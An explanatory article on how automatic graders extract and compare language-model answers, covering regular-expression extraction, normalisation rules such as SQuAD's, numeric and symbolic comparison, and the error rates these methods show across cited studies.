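# Automatic grading of language-model answers by exact match, numeric tolerance and element-wise comparison

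## What an automatic answer grader does and how it can be wrong

An automatic answer grader is a program that marks a language model's answers right or wrong. A language model is an AI system that takes in text and writes text back, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. To test how well a model does arithmetic or chemistry, for example, researchers assemble a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer (many papers call it the "gold answer"). The model responds in free text. The grader compares each response with the reference answer, and the model's score is the share of responses the grader accepts.

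The same programs also help to train models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a standard way to make models reason better. In this method, a model attempts a problem several times, a grader marks each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. People who work on training usually call the grader a "verifier". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors these programs make. Such errors end up in the trained model, because training optimises for what the grader rewards rather than what its designer intended.

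A person can usually mark an answer against a key easily, but this is harder for a program because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the field's "Key Problem" and point out that the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the form of the answer so that a simple program can check it. Multiple-choice questions restrict it the most. Final-answer grading restricts it less, because the model can write any amount of reasoning and the program checks only the short answer at the end.

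### One answer, stage by stage

Suppose a model is asked, "A snail crawls 30 centimetres in 60 minutes. How many centimetres does it crawl per minute?" The reference answer is 0.5. The prompt also includes a format instruction to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER:", called the answer marker, followed by the answer. The model replies that thirty divided by sixty is one half, and ends with "FINAL ANSWER: 1/2 cm."

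Next, the program extracts the answer by searching the response for the marker and keeping the text after it, which is "1/2 cm." including the full stop. It then normalises the extracted answer and the reference answer by applying the same fixed rules to both. These rules trim spaces, remove the final full stop and delete any unit on the program's list, so the extracted answer becomes "1/2" and the reference answer stays "0.5". The two strings differ, so an exact match fails. However, if both strings can be read as numbers, this grader also converts them and compares their values. The difference is zero, so the program accepts the answer and the response scores 1.

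Small changes to the model's wording or to the grader could have changed that score from 1 to 0, even with the arithmetic right. If the model had written "so the snail covers half a centimetre a minute" and stopped there, extraction would have found no marker and returned nothing. If the programmer had left "cm" off the list of units, the conversion to a number would have failed. A grader with no numeric rule would have stopped after the exact match failed.

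Graders in use work in much the same way. For MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a procedure that takes the last expression inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula, and normalises it under two separate sets of rules, accepting a match under either. If neither produces a match, the program compares the answers as numbers with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and as a last resort it uses computer algebra to check whether the difference between the two expressions is zero. Other graders are much shorter. The software library in NVIDIA's *Scoring* documentation includes a function that lowercases and strips " Paris. " so that it matches "paris", and another that takes the last number in the response.

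The mathematics grader for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, rejected correct answers at every stage. The test required each response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the grader failed to extract the correct fraction, 1/9, from a response that ended "So it's" and then the fraction, because the required sentence was missing. It extracted an answer of "100%" but could not parse the percent sign. Even when it had parsed both the model's answer and the reference answer, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, replaced the grader.

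### Three questions inside one score

A score of 0 on the snail question could mean that the model cannot divide, that it can divide but ignored the format instruction, or that it divided correctly and followed the format but the program failed to recognise its answer. The benchmark reports the same score in all three cases.

Format failures can be measured separately from wrong answers. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in English and Bengali and scored every response in three ways. Exact match required the right answer in the instructed format. A second language model judged whether the response was right in substance, whatever its format. The "response error rate" was the share of responses that did not begin with any valid answer, right or wrong, so it measured only format failures. In English, the small model Mistral 7B scored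 0.170 by exact match and 0.627 by the judge, with a response error rate of 0.733. The exact-match score alone would suggest that the model knew very little.

Format failures and recognition failures can also occur separately. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared a text-matching grader with a more lenient standard and split the lost points by whether the program could not find an answer or found one but failed to match it. On mathematics, Llama-3 70B lost about 30 points, nearly all because the program could not find an answer. Gemma-3 4B also lost about 30 points on questions about a given passage, but there the program found practically every answer. The model had followed the format, but its answers were too wordy for the comparison. A clearer format instruction might help Llama but would not help Gemma.

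Whether to deduct a mark for a format failure is a choice, and researchers differ. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a real skill but think it should not count in a measure of mathematics or factual knowledge. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a response with no extractable answer as wrong, arguing that the failure partly reflects how well the model follows instructions in the language of the test. One of the models it tested, Gemma-3-4B-It, gave no extractable answer in 97.99% of its Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones, a gap that is probably due partly to weaker Korean.

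Both positions seem defensible as long as readers can tell which one produced the score, which is easy to record. NVIDIA's library logs a response with no extractable answer as a "format_error", separate from refusals and timeouts. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) stores the grading method with every verdict, so that answers that passed the strict rules can be distinguished from those accepted only by a fallback. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, since otherwise a model can fail because the description was unclear.

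The problem persists with better models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) sets linguistics puzzles and compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can remove the credit for all the correct items after it. Light clean-up of the output, such as removing item labels, raised the score of one Claude Opus model from 61.0 to 75.1.

### Equivalent for which question?

Whether two answers are the same can depend on the question. In the snail problem, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. If the question also said "Give your answer as a fraction", they would not be, because a model that wrote 0.5 would not have followed the instruction. A typical rule-based grader can't take that instruction into account, because it receives only the extracted answer and the reference answer.

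Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, used questions about Wikipedia passages to show that whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most, because the question already contains the word "teachers", but it could not for most other questions. A sea-level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" is equivalent to "50–140 cm" if the question does not name a unit. Bulian and colleagues also point out that equivalence is asymmetric. An answer that adds relevant detail to the reference deserves full credit, but one that omits relevant detail does not. Swapping the answer and the reference can therefore change the correct verdict, but a symmetric test such as exact match gives the same verdict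 either way.

Someone therefore has to decide what counts as equivalent before the program runs, either for the whole benchmark or for each question. When the grader is itself a language model, its instructions can leave that decision to the model. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) tells the model to determine first whether the question requires an exact match or allows equivalent answers. When the grader uses fixed rules, the decision is written into the code. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises setting the normalisation rules in advance, to suit the task, and not changing them after seeing the model's mistakes. This matters most when the person changing the rules also wants the model to score well.

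### Counting the errors

A grader can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. It can also return no verdict because it crashed or ran out of time. In an example with invented counts, a careful person has checked 100 responses by hand and a grader has processed the same 100.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
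| Correct answers | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 37 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100 |

The grader produces 8 false negatives and 2 false positives. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 96% (48 of 50). Recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, is 80% (48 of 60). Coverage, the share of inputs on which the grader returns any verdict, is 95% (95 of 100). The model's true score is 60%, but it gets 50% if the benchmark gives no credit for answers without a verdict.

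Rule-based graders in mathematics typically have high precision and lower recall. Gupta and Joshi report precision of at least 0.99 and average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. Precision also depends on how many of the graded answers are correct. If the grader in the table marked a weaker model, with 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and accepted the same proportion of each as before, it would accept 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Its precision would drop from 96% to 80%. The benchmark score would be 20%, which matches the model's true accuracy, but only because the 4 correct answers it rejected and the 4 wrong answers it accepted cancel out in the total.

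Coverage needs its own column because a grader that crashes can look accurate. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, notes that a grader which crashed on every wrong answer of some type would have a false-positive rate of zero for that type, as if it had correctly rejected them all. Xin therefore recommends reporting the error rate both over all inputs and over only those that received a verdict. Among inputs that received a verdict, the grader in the table accepts 48 of 56 correct answers, or 86%. The difference between the two rates can be large. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of Korean university-entrance mathematics problems, fixed rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of 95,072 responses. Where they did, their verdict agreed with a language-model judge 99.31% of the time.

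All these figures also assume that the correct answers are known, but the stored reference answer is sometimes wrong. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the reference answer is wrong, a program can compare answers correctly and still reject the right one. Gupta and Joshi point out that "correct" is also ambiguous, because a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a true positive if only the answer matters and a false positive if the reasoning does. Final-answer graders use the first definition, since they check only the answer.

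### The case for fixed rules

Although short grading programs can fail in many ways, people still use them for obvious practical reasons instead of asking a capable language model whether two answers agree. A rule-based grader, one made only of fixed rules, costs almost nothing to run and handles a response in a fraction of a second, which matters a lot when training produces millions of responses. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity, reproducibility and ease of debugging as strengths of graders written in code.

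Reproducibility probably matters most. The same software gives the same response the same grade every time, on any computer. Two laboratories that use the same grader can therefore compare scores without worrying that a judge model's version or prompt differed between them. A rule-based grader also avoids the circularity that Biderman and colleagues describe, because it doesn't use a language model to mark answers.

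An error in a rule-based grader can be traced to specific code, unlike a misjudgment by a language model. Xin found that one common type of grader accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of 10⁻⁴, or one part in ten thousand. Anyone can read, dispute and change that number. The mathematics test on the Open LLM Leaderboard had much worse faults, which Hugging Face fixed by changing three lines of code to call a better grader. It then re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

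Hard questions don't require a sophisticated grader either. FrontierMath problems can take a specialist days to solve, yet a program marks the answers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) explains that each problem must have an answer that a script can check, such as an exact integer or a matrix, and that guessing should succeed less than 1% of the time. The model submits a small Python function that returns an object of a stated type, so the grader doesn't have to find the answer in prose. A rule-based grader is limited by the form of the answer rather than the difficulty of the problem, so it suits an integer answer to a very hard problem but not a paragraph of explanation.

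Current graders often apply rules first and use a language model only as a fallback. For questions that require web search, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks for an exact match against a list of accepted answers. It marks matching answers correct and uses a language model to grade only the rest.

Fixed rules give the same verdict on the same answer every time. This consistency is a reason to use them, but it is also the strongest point against them, because they repeat their mistakes too. If the program cannot parse "1/2 cm", a model that tends to write units loses the mark on every such question, and rerunning the benchmark will not average out the loss.

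## Finding the final answer in the response

Every later grading step works on the text that extraction returns. If the program takes the 60 from "60 minutes" as the answer to the snail question, even a perfect comparison will mark the response wrong. Researchers can measure how much the extraction rule matters by grading the same saved responses under several rules. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

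The model scored 90.37% when the grader took the last number in each response as the answer. A strict rule that accepted only a number after "####", the answer marker in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%. A rule that searched for answer phrases and equals signs gave only 54.59%, possibly because a worked solution contains many equals signs and most of them precede intermediate results. The last-number rule marked a net 33 more responses correct than the strict rule. Someone would have to read the responses on which the two rules disagreed to know whether the model gave the right answer without the marker or only mentioned the right number by chance.

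### The common rules

Most extraction rules are regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the text to search for. In the pattern `FINAL ANSWER:\s*(.+)`, for example, `\s*` matches any amount of blank space and `(.+)` captures the rest of the line. The table shows the usual rules applied to invented answers to the snail question, where the correct answer is 0.5, or B for the option-letter rule.

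| Rule | What the program looks for | Ending it reads correctly | Ending it misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | `FINAL ANSWER:\s*(.+)` | "FINAL ANSWER: 0.5" | "My answer is 0.5" (finds nothing) |
| Box | the contents of `\boxed{...}` | `\boxed{0.5}` | "0.5" in bold type (finds nothing) |
| JSON field | the value stored under `"answer"` | `{"answer": 0.5}` | `{"answer": 0.5 cm}` (not valid JSON) |
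| Tag | the text between `<answer>` and `</answer>` | `<answer>0.5</answer>` | `<answer>0.5` (tag never closes) |
| Lone option letter | the last match of `\b[A-D]\b` | "So it must be B." | "It is B, not C." (takes C) |
| Last number | the last match of `-?\d+(\.\d+)?` | "It crawls 0.5 cm." | "It crawls 0.5 cm in 1 minute." (takes 1) |

A grader can find the answer by a fixed phrase, a box, a JSON field or a tag only if the model uses that format, so the prompt has to specify it, as the assistant benchmark GAIA does with its answer template. The lone-letter and last-number rules don't require a particular format, but they match something in almost any response, even if that letter or number wasn't given as the answer.

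Small details of a pattern can change the grade. A box pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so the program has to count braces, as the grader in *SLMJury* (2026) does. The number pattern in the table extracts "000" from "12,000" because it doesn't allow for commas. The *SLMJury* grader avoids this by looking for numbers with comma-separated groups before it tries the last number.

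Patterns that extract option letters can match letters in ordinary text. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has ten options per question, labelled A to J. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, reproduce the patterns in its standard grader. One pattern takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. If a model writes "Option C fits best, I think", that pattern returns the pronoun "I", which is also the label of the ninth option. Another pattern, `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`, doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so it extracts B from "the answer is Boron", whichever option boron is.

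### First match or last match

A response often contains several pieces of text that fit the pattern, so the programmer has to choose which one counts. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tries 18 patterns in order on multiple-choice responses and keeps the first match. Nowak and colleagues keep the last occurrence of each pattern. *SLMJury* searches multiple-choice responses from the end, so that the model's final answer overrides options mentioned earlier.

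Taking the last match works well for models that reason before they answer. If a model writes, "The answer is 2. Wait, I divided the wrong way round. The answer is 0.5," a first-match rule grades the 2 instead of the corrected answer. But some models answer first and explain afterwards, as in "B. Option C would be right if the question asked for minutes per centimetre." A rule that takes the last standalone letter extracts C and marks the correct answer wrong.

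Neither a first-match nor a last-match rule helps when a response gives several final answers. Molfese and colleagues show a response that works through four statements about the function x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 and concludes that the correct answer is A, then B, then C, then D. The correct answer is A, which states that the function has three real roots. A first-match rule therefore accepts the response and a last-match rule rejects it, but the human annotators recorded that it contained no valid answer.

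### Strict rules and fallbacks

A strict grader accepts one form of answer and treats everything else as no answer. Many graders instead try a series of rules, from most specific to loosest. For GSM8K, *SLMJury* first tries the text after the last "####", then the last box, phrases such as "final answer is", numbers with comma-separated groups, and finally the last number anywhere. For multiple-choice questions, it uses six rules, the last of which converts a digit from 1 to 4 into a letter from A to D. This rule could extract C from a response that never names an option but ends "in 3 steps".

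Fallbacks suit researchers who don't want a model to lose a mark over a format failure. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses them for this reason, but if its grader finds no boxed answer, it takes the last number or lone option letter only from the final 160 characters of the response. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams, extracts multiple-choice answers with regular expressions and sends malformed responses to a language model.

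A fallback runs only on responses that broke the format, including those most likely to be unfinished, confused or off topic. It can therefore make many mistakes on the responses it handles while the grader looks accurate overall. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction was right for 98.5% of 200 random responses checked by hand. This suggests that extraction was accurate on average, but the study covered 31 models. If the sample was spread evenly, it held only six or seven responses from each, too few to reveal one model with an unusual way of writing answers.

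A more elaborate method looks for the part of the response that seems to contain the answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which evaluates a data analysis system, describes a program that splits the output into blocks. It scores each block by how many words it shares with the question and adds a bonus for phrases such as "therefore" or "the answer is". Responses with a higher-scoring block were more likely to pass the strict grader, so the score could help pick out responses for a person to check, which a plain last-number rule can't do.

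### Correct answers that extraction misses

The simplest cause of a false negative is a missing marker, as in the previous section's leaderboard example. A slightly different marker has the same effect. If the pattern is "Answer:" and the model puts the word in bold, its raw text may be `**Answer**: 0.5`, and the two asterisks before the colon prevent a match.

The last-number rule fails when the response contains another number after the answer. If a model correctly answers "The snail crawls 0.5 centimetres per minute, or 30 centimetres in an hour", the program extracts 30 instead of 0.5. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that correct answers were most commonly marked wrong because the model phrased its answer as a sentence and added extra information at the end.

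An answer can also be split over two boxes. Asked for both solutions of an equation, a model may write `x = \boxed{2}` or `x = \boxed{-3}`, while the reference answer is "−3, 2". A rule that takes the last box extracts only −3, so the comparison fails. The program could join all the boxes, but then a correct response that also boxes an intermediate result would be marked wrong.

### Wrong answers that extraction lets through

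The most serious false positives in these studies come from unfinished responses. Evaluation software limits response length, and a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) shows how a permissive fallback handles such responses. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, 347 true theorems to see whether it recognised them as true. One prompt asked for a counterexample but let the model say that none existed, and the other asked directly whether the theorem was true or false.

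Zouak and colleagues' original software looked for a properly stated verdict and, if there was none, took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. Since every theorem in the set was true, a stray "true" in unfinished reasoning earned full credit. The researchers then regraded the responses with a strict rule that required the model to commit to a verdict.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Counterexample prompt, strict | Counterexample prompt, permissive | True/false prompt, strict | True/false prompt, permissive |
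|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| After imitating counterexamples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| After reinforcement learning, no partial credit | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The choice of rule barely changed the trained versions' scores, because they had learned to state a verdict in the required form. It greatly changed the score of the untrained model, which stated no verdict on 62% of the items. With the counterexample prompt, the best training method raised the score from 0.27 to 0.65 under the strict rule but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.69 under the permissive rule.

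The strict scores seem much better to report. For the true/false prompt, Zouak and colleagues confirmed that every response without a verdict was unfinished, so the strict rule had not discarded answers in unfamiliar wording. But a low strict score doesn't show that the untrained model couldn't recognise a true theorem, because it might have reached the right verdict in a longer response, and they call their figures for it conservative. Restricting the fallback to the final 160 characters would not have solved the problem either, because the end of a truncated response is still unfinished reasoning. The software that runs the model can usually record whether a response ended normally, so a better safeguard would be to use fallbacks only on responses that did.

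Some graders skip extraction and accept any response that contains the reference answer. This also produces false positives, because a long answer or a list is more likely to contain the right name somewhere. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which studies question answering from conflicting sources, first used this rule and scored its own system at 48.9 on one benchmark. Under a strict rule the score fell to 19.2, while the scores of the simpler systems used for comparison changed by only a few points. The loose rule had accepted 435 answers longer than six words from the new system, against 32 from a plain reading model. The same rule had supplied the system's training labels, which had probably biased the system toward long answers.

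The same work also had the opposite problem. Its prompt asked models to list possible answers with the most likely first, and the grader kept only the first item. One Llama model scored 14.0 under that rule and 27.5 when the grader considered the whole answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* treats the truncation as a flaw. I agree when the separator cut up an answer by accident, but credit for a correct second or third guess is harder to defend unless the benchmark sets the number of allowed guesses in advance.

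### The same responses under three graders

The studies so far compare extraction rules. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post on researcher Zhengze Zhou's website, separates the effect of extraction from that of comparison. It applied three graders to the same Qwen3-8B responses, eight for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark.

The "Answer:" grader searched the last 300 characters of the response for the word "Answer:" and compared what followed with the reference answer as text, after normalisation. The model scored 18.55% with this grader. The box-fallback grader worked the same way but looked for a box when it found no "Answer:", and the model scored 78.15%. The model scored 96.35% with Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library that replaced the faulty leaderboard grader. Math-Verify has its own extraction rules and uses symbolic comparison,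 which tests by algebra whether two expressions are equal.

Adding the box fallback changed only the extraction, so extraction accounts for 59.60 points of the gap. The post attributes the other 18.20 points to comparison, since the text-based graders rejected answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. This division is approximate, because switching to Math-Verify also changed the extraction rules. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, support it. All AIME answers are whole numbers, which have few alternative forms, and switching to Math-Verify added only 2.50 points on the 2024 problems and 1.25 on the 2025 problems. The box fallback had added more than 60 points on each.

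So many answers lacked the "Answer:" line because the prompt and the model's training called for different formats. The prompt, from a set of training problems called DAPO-Math, told the model to write "Answer:" and its answer on the last line, but Qwen3 had been trained to finish with a box. The model sometimes wrote both, but often it wrote only the box. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by Sang, Xu and colleagues, describes how the problem was first noticed. With the "Answer:" pattern, Qwen3 models scored 20 to more than 40 points below their published MATH-500 results.

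Training with CRISP changed the format of Qwen3-8B's responses, and the graders gave conflicting results on whether the model had improved. CRISP teaches a model to reason more briefly by imitating its own responses to a prompt that asks it to be concise. After 100 training steps, the model's responses to MATH-500 were 59% shorter. They also used plainer notation, such as 1/2 instead of a typeset fraction, and more of them ended with an "Answer:" line and no box.

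| Model on MATH-500 | "Answer:" grader | Box-fallback grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

The 8B model gained 66 points under the "Answer:" grader but lost more than three under Math-Verify. Much of that loss was also an extraction failure. When an answer is not in a box, Math-Verify's default rules extract only numbers and simple arithmetic, so they could not extract "Answer: Evelyn" or "Answer: B", although the model had followed the prompt exactly.

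The post therefore tried a fourth grader, which runs Math-Verify twice, once as usual and once with the text after "Answer:" placed in a box, and accepts the response if either run succeeds. This grader accepted 129 more of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses, raising its score to about 96.2%. It added at most 0.73 points to any untrained model's score, so the 8B model's real loss was less than one point. The trained 14B model's score rose to about 96.5%, which turns an apparent loss of 3.5 points into a gain of at least 1.2.

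The post advises researchers to apply the same grader to the original and the trained model. This is necessary but not sufficient, because each column of the table uses one grader for both models and the direction of the change still differs between columns. The grader also has to recognise the answer formats that both models use.

Zouak and colleagues found a similar effect. Their model scored 0.13 on MATH-500 before training and 0.55 after imitating a set of counterexamples, and they attribute part of that increase to the model learning to follow the answer template. On GSM8K, where the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, imitation barely changed the score (0.83 before and 0.82 after). Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.88, which is better evidence of improved reasoning.

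### Regular expressions against human readers

When graders disagree, people have to read the responses to find out which one is right. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems written to resemble GSM8K. Their software took the last number in each response and required an exact match. For 11 models, human annotators also extracted the answers.

Every model scored higher with human extraction, by about 5 points on average, but the gains varied widely. Llama 3 70B rose from 0.895 to 0.901, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 0.825 to 0.952 and Claude 3 Sonnet from 0.744 to 0.933. Claude 3 Opus moved from eighth of the 11 models to first. A few of the recovered answers had been marked wrong because of how they were compared, such as "24.0" for 24. These models are now old, but a consistent habit of phrasing can move newer models down a ranking too.

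Zhang and colleagues were testing whether models did worse on new problems than on the familiar ones in GSM8K, and the errors affected that comparison much less. Models lost marks for the same phrasing on both sets, so most of the error cancelled in the difference between the two scores.

*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often programs extracted the same answer as a human annotator. On tasks held back from training, the best of three widely used evaluation packages extracted 74.38% of answers correctly. A small language model (500 million parameters) that Yu and colleagues had trained for extraction got 93.42% right. The packages' extraction rules also gave Llama 3 8B different scores on GSM8K (80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%).

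Not every extraction error causes a grading error. If the model's answer is wrong and the program extracts nothing, the response correctly scores 0. The package that extracted 74.38% of answers correctly gave the right verdict on 88.70% of responses. Extraction errors lower good models' scores more, because more of their answers are correct.

Yu and colleagues built both the test and the winning program, so an independent comparison is useful. Molfese and colleagues collected 1,000 multiple-choice responses from five models, using 50 questions and four kinds of prompt, and had people extract the answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and reported it on a scale where 100 is perfect.

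| Prompt | 18 regular expressions | xFinder, 8-billion-parameter version | Human annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first, then write "Answer:" and a letter | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Write "Answer:" and a letter | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Question with five solved examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

The trained extractor was better here too, but by much less than in its developers' own test. It had almost no advantage over the 18 patterns when the responses were short and regular. Both methods did worst when the model reasoned before answering, as most models now do on hard questions.

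A trained extractor also makes mistakes that pattern matching cannot. Molfese and colleagues created responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose stated answer was another, and responses that argued for two different options. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder recognised only 1.3% of the contradictory responses and 3.3% of those arguing for two options as invalid. When they gave it text that listed the options and broke off before choosing one, it returned a letter in up to 67.6% of cases, and these letters were correct more often than chance. It was apparently answering some of the questions itself, which would credit the tested model with correct answers it had not given.

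Newer models often follow the requested format closely, at least on multiple-choice tests. Nowak and colleagues counted how often each of their patterns supplied the answer for 13 open models on MMLU-Pro. They had adapted the benchmark's patterns because their prompt asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. Matching the phrase "answer is" was enough to extract the answer from more than 95% of responses from ten of the models, and from 99.75% of Nemotron-Cascade-8B's.

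The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b, at 91.82%, and two DeepSeek models, at 83.75% and 72.75%. The DeepSeek failures came mainly from missing spaces in the output. The grader fell back on the last sentence in 17.09% of the lower-scoring DeepSeek model's responses, a problem that an average over the 13 models would have hidden. MMLU-Pro's standard grader uses a random choice as its last fallback instead. If it had chosen at random among ten options for all of those responses, they would have added about 1.7 points to the score, regardless of how many were correct.

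### What a format instruction costs

One remedy is to tell the model exactly how to write its answer. In the multiple-choice study, telling the model to write only "Answer:" and a letter raised the patterns' agreement with human readers from 90.7 to 97.9. The number of responses without a valid answer also fell, from 16 of 250 to 5.

But the same instruction can lower the model's true performance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, when told to answer in the fixed form, and 75.8% when told to reason first. xFinder extracted the answers in both cases. Averaged over the five models, the fixed form scored 2.3 points below the prompt that contained only the question across all subjects, and about 5 points below it in science and mathematics. The prompts made little difference in the humanities, where the questions depend more on recall.

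Poor extraction can hide the benefit of reasoning. With regular expressions, Llama 2 7B scored 43.1% in the fixed form and 37.7% when it reasoned first, so reasoning appeared to make the model worse. With xFinder, the two scores were 43.3% and 43.7%.

Molfese and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between constraining the format and letting the model write freely, but the loss of accuracy seems to come from answering without reasoning, not from the format of the last line. Their prompt that asked for reasoning also told the model to finish with "Answer:" and a letter, exactly as the constrained prompt did. Asking for reasoning followed by a marked answer is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't make extraction easy. Of the 250 responses to that prompt, 29 had no valid answer, 10 of them because the model reached the length limit.

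The best format also differs between models. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard prompts for GSM8K that use different examples. The examples in one end with "####" and a number, and those in the other end with "The answer is" and a number. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 0.187 with the "####" prompt and 0.760 with the other. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the "####" prompt, scoring 0.895 compared with 0.802. The choice of examples may explain some of this, but the format is probably the main cause of a fourfold difference on school arithmetic.

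## Comparing text by exact match, normalisation and symbolic parsing

Once the program has extracted an answer, it checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. The simplest test is exact match, which requires the two strings to have the same characters in the same order. If the reference answer to the snail question is "0.5", then "0.50", ".5" and "0.5." with a full stop all fail.

On raw text, exact match accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects many right ones, so most graders normalise both strings first. The grader accepts an answer a for a reference answer r when N(a) = N(r), where N applies all the normalisation rules. Each rule makes some different strings identical. Lowercasing merges "Paris" and "paris", which removes a false negative, but it also merges "Turkey" and "turkey", which could be a country and a bird.

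Adding a rule at the end of the list never turns an acceptance into a rejection, because two identical strings stay identical when the same rule is applied to both. An extra final rule can therefore remove false negatives and add false positives, but never the reverse. This only holds if both strings go through the same rules. If a grader lowercased the response and removed "the" but left the reference unchanged, it would compare "hague" with "The Hague" and reject a response that had copied the reference exactly. A rule inserted earlier in the list can break matches, because the later rules then receive different text.

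### The SQuAD rules

One widely copied set of rules comes from a reading test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with an answer that is a stretch of text from the article. The official grading script, which Hugging Face hosts, applies four rules to the response and to every reference answer, in this order:

1. Change capitals to lower case.
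2. Delete punctuation.
3. Replace the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. Reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to one space.

A response passes if it then matches any of the reference answers. The table shows what the rules do to some invented hard cases.

| Reference answer | After the rules | Wrong answer that also matches |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | vitamin | vitamin |
| -5 | 5 | 5 |
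| 3.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 12 |
| C++ | c | C |
| The Who | who | WHO |
| A | (empty string) | no answer at all |

Most of these would rarely matter on SQuAD. Dates and other numbers make up only 19.8% of its answers, and a system has to pick its answer from the passage, so it could answer "35" for "3.5" only if the passage also contained 35. They matter more for a model that does its own arithmetic, because it might lose a minus sign or misplace a decimal point. The last row is a problem on multiple-choice tests. If extraction returns an empty string when it finds nothing, the grader gives credit for a missing answer whenever the right option is A, which would be about a quarter of the questions on a four-option test.

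The rules also leave false negatives. Deleting the hyphen turns "half-life" into "halflife", which doesn't match "half life". The script deletes only the punctuation on an ordinary English keyboard, so it removes the straight apostrophe from "O'Brien" but keeps a curly one. It also deletes a hyphen used as a minus sign but keeps a typographic minus, so minus five can become either "5" or "−5".

Even people's answers often fail exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three human answers to each test question and graded the second against the others. It matched only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

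SQuAD therefore has a second measure, F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the response's words that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the longer phrase is the response, it has four words after "the" is removed, and two of them are in the reference. The fractions are 1/2 and 1, so F1 is 2/3. People scored 86.8% on this measure.

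### Storing more than one accepted answer

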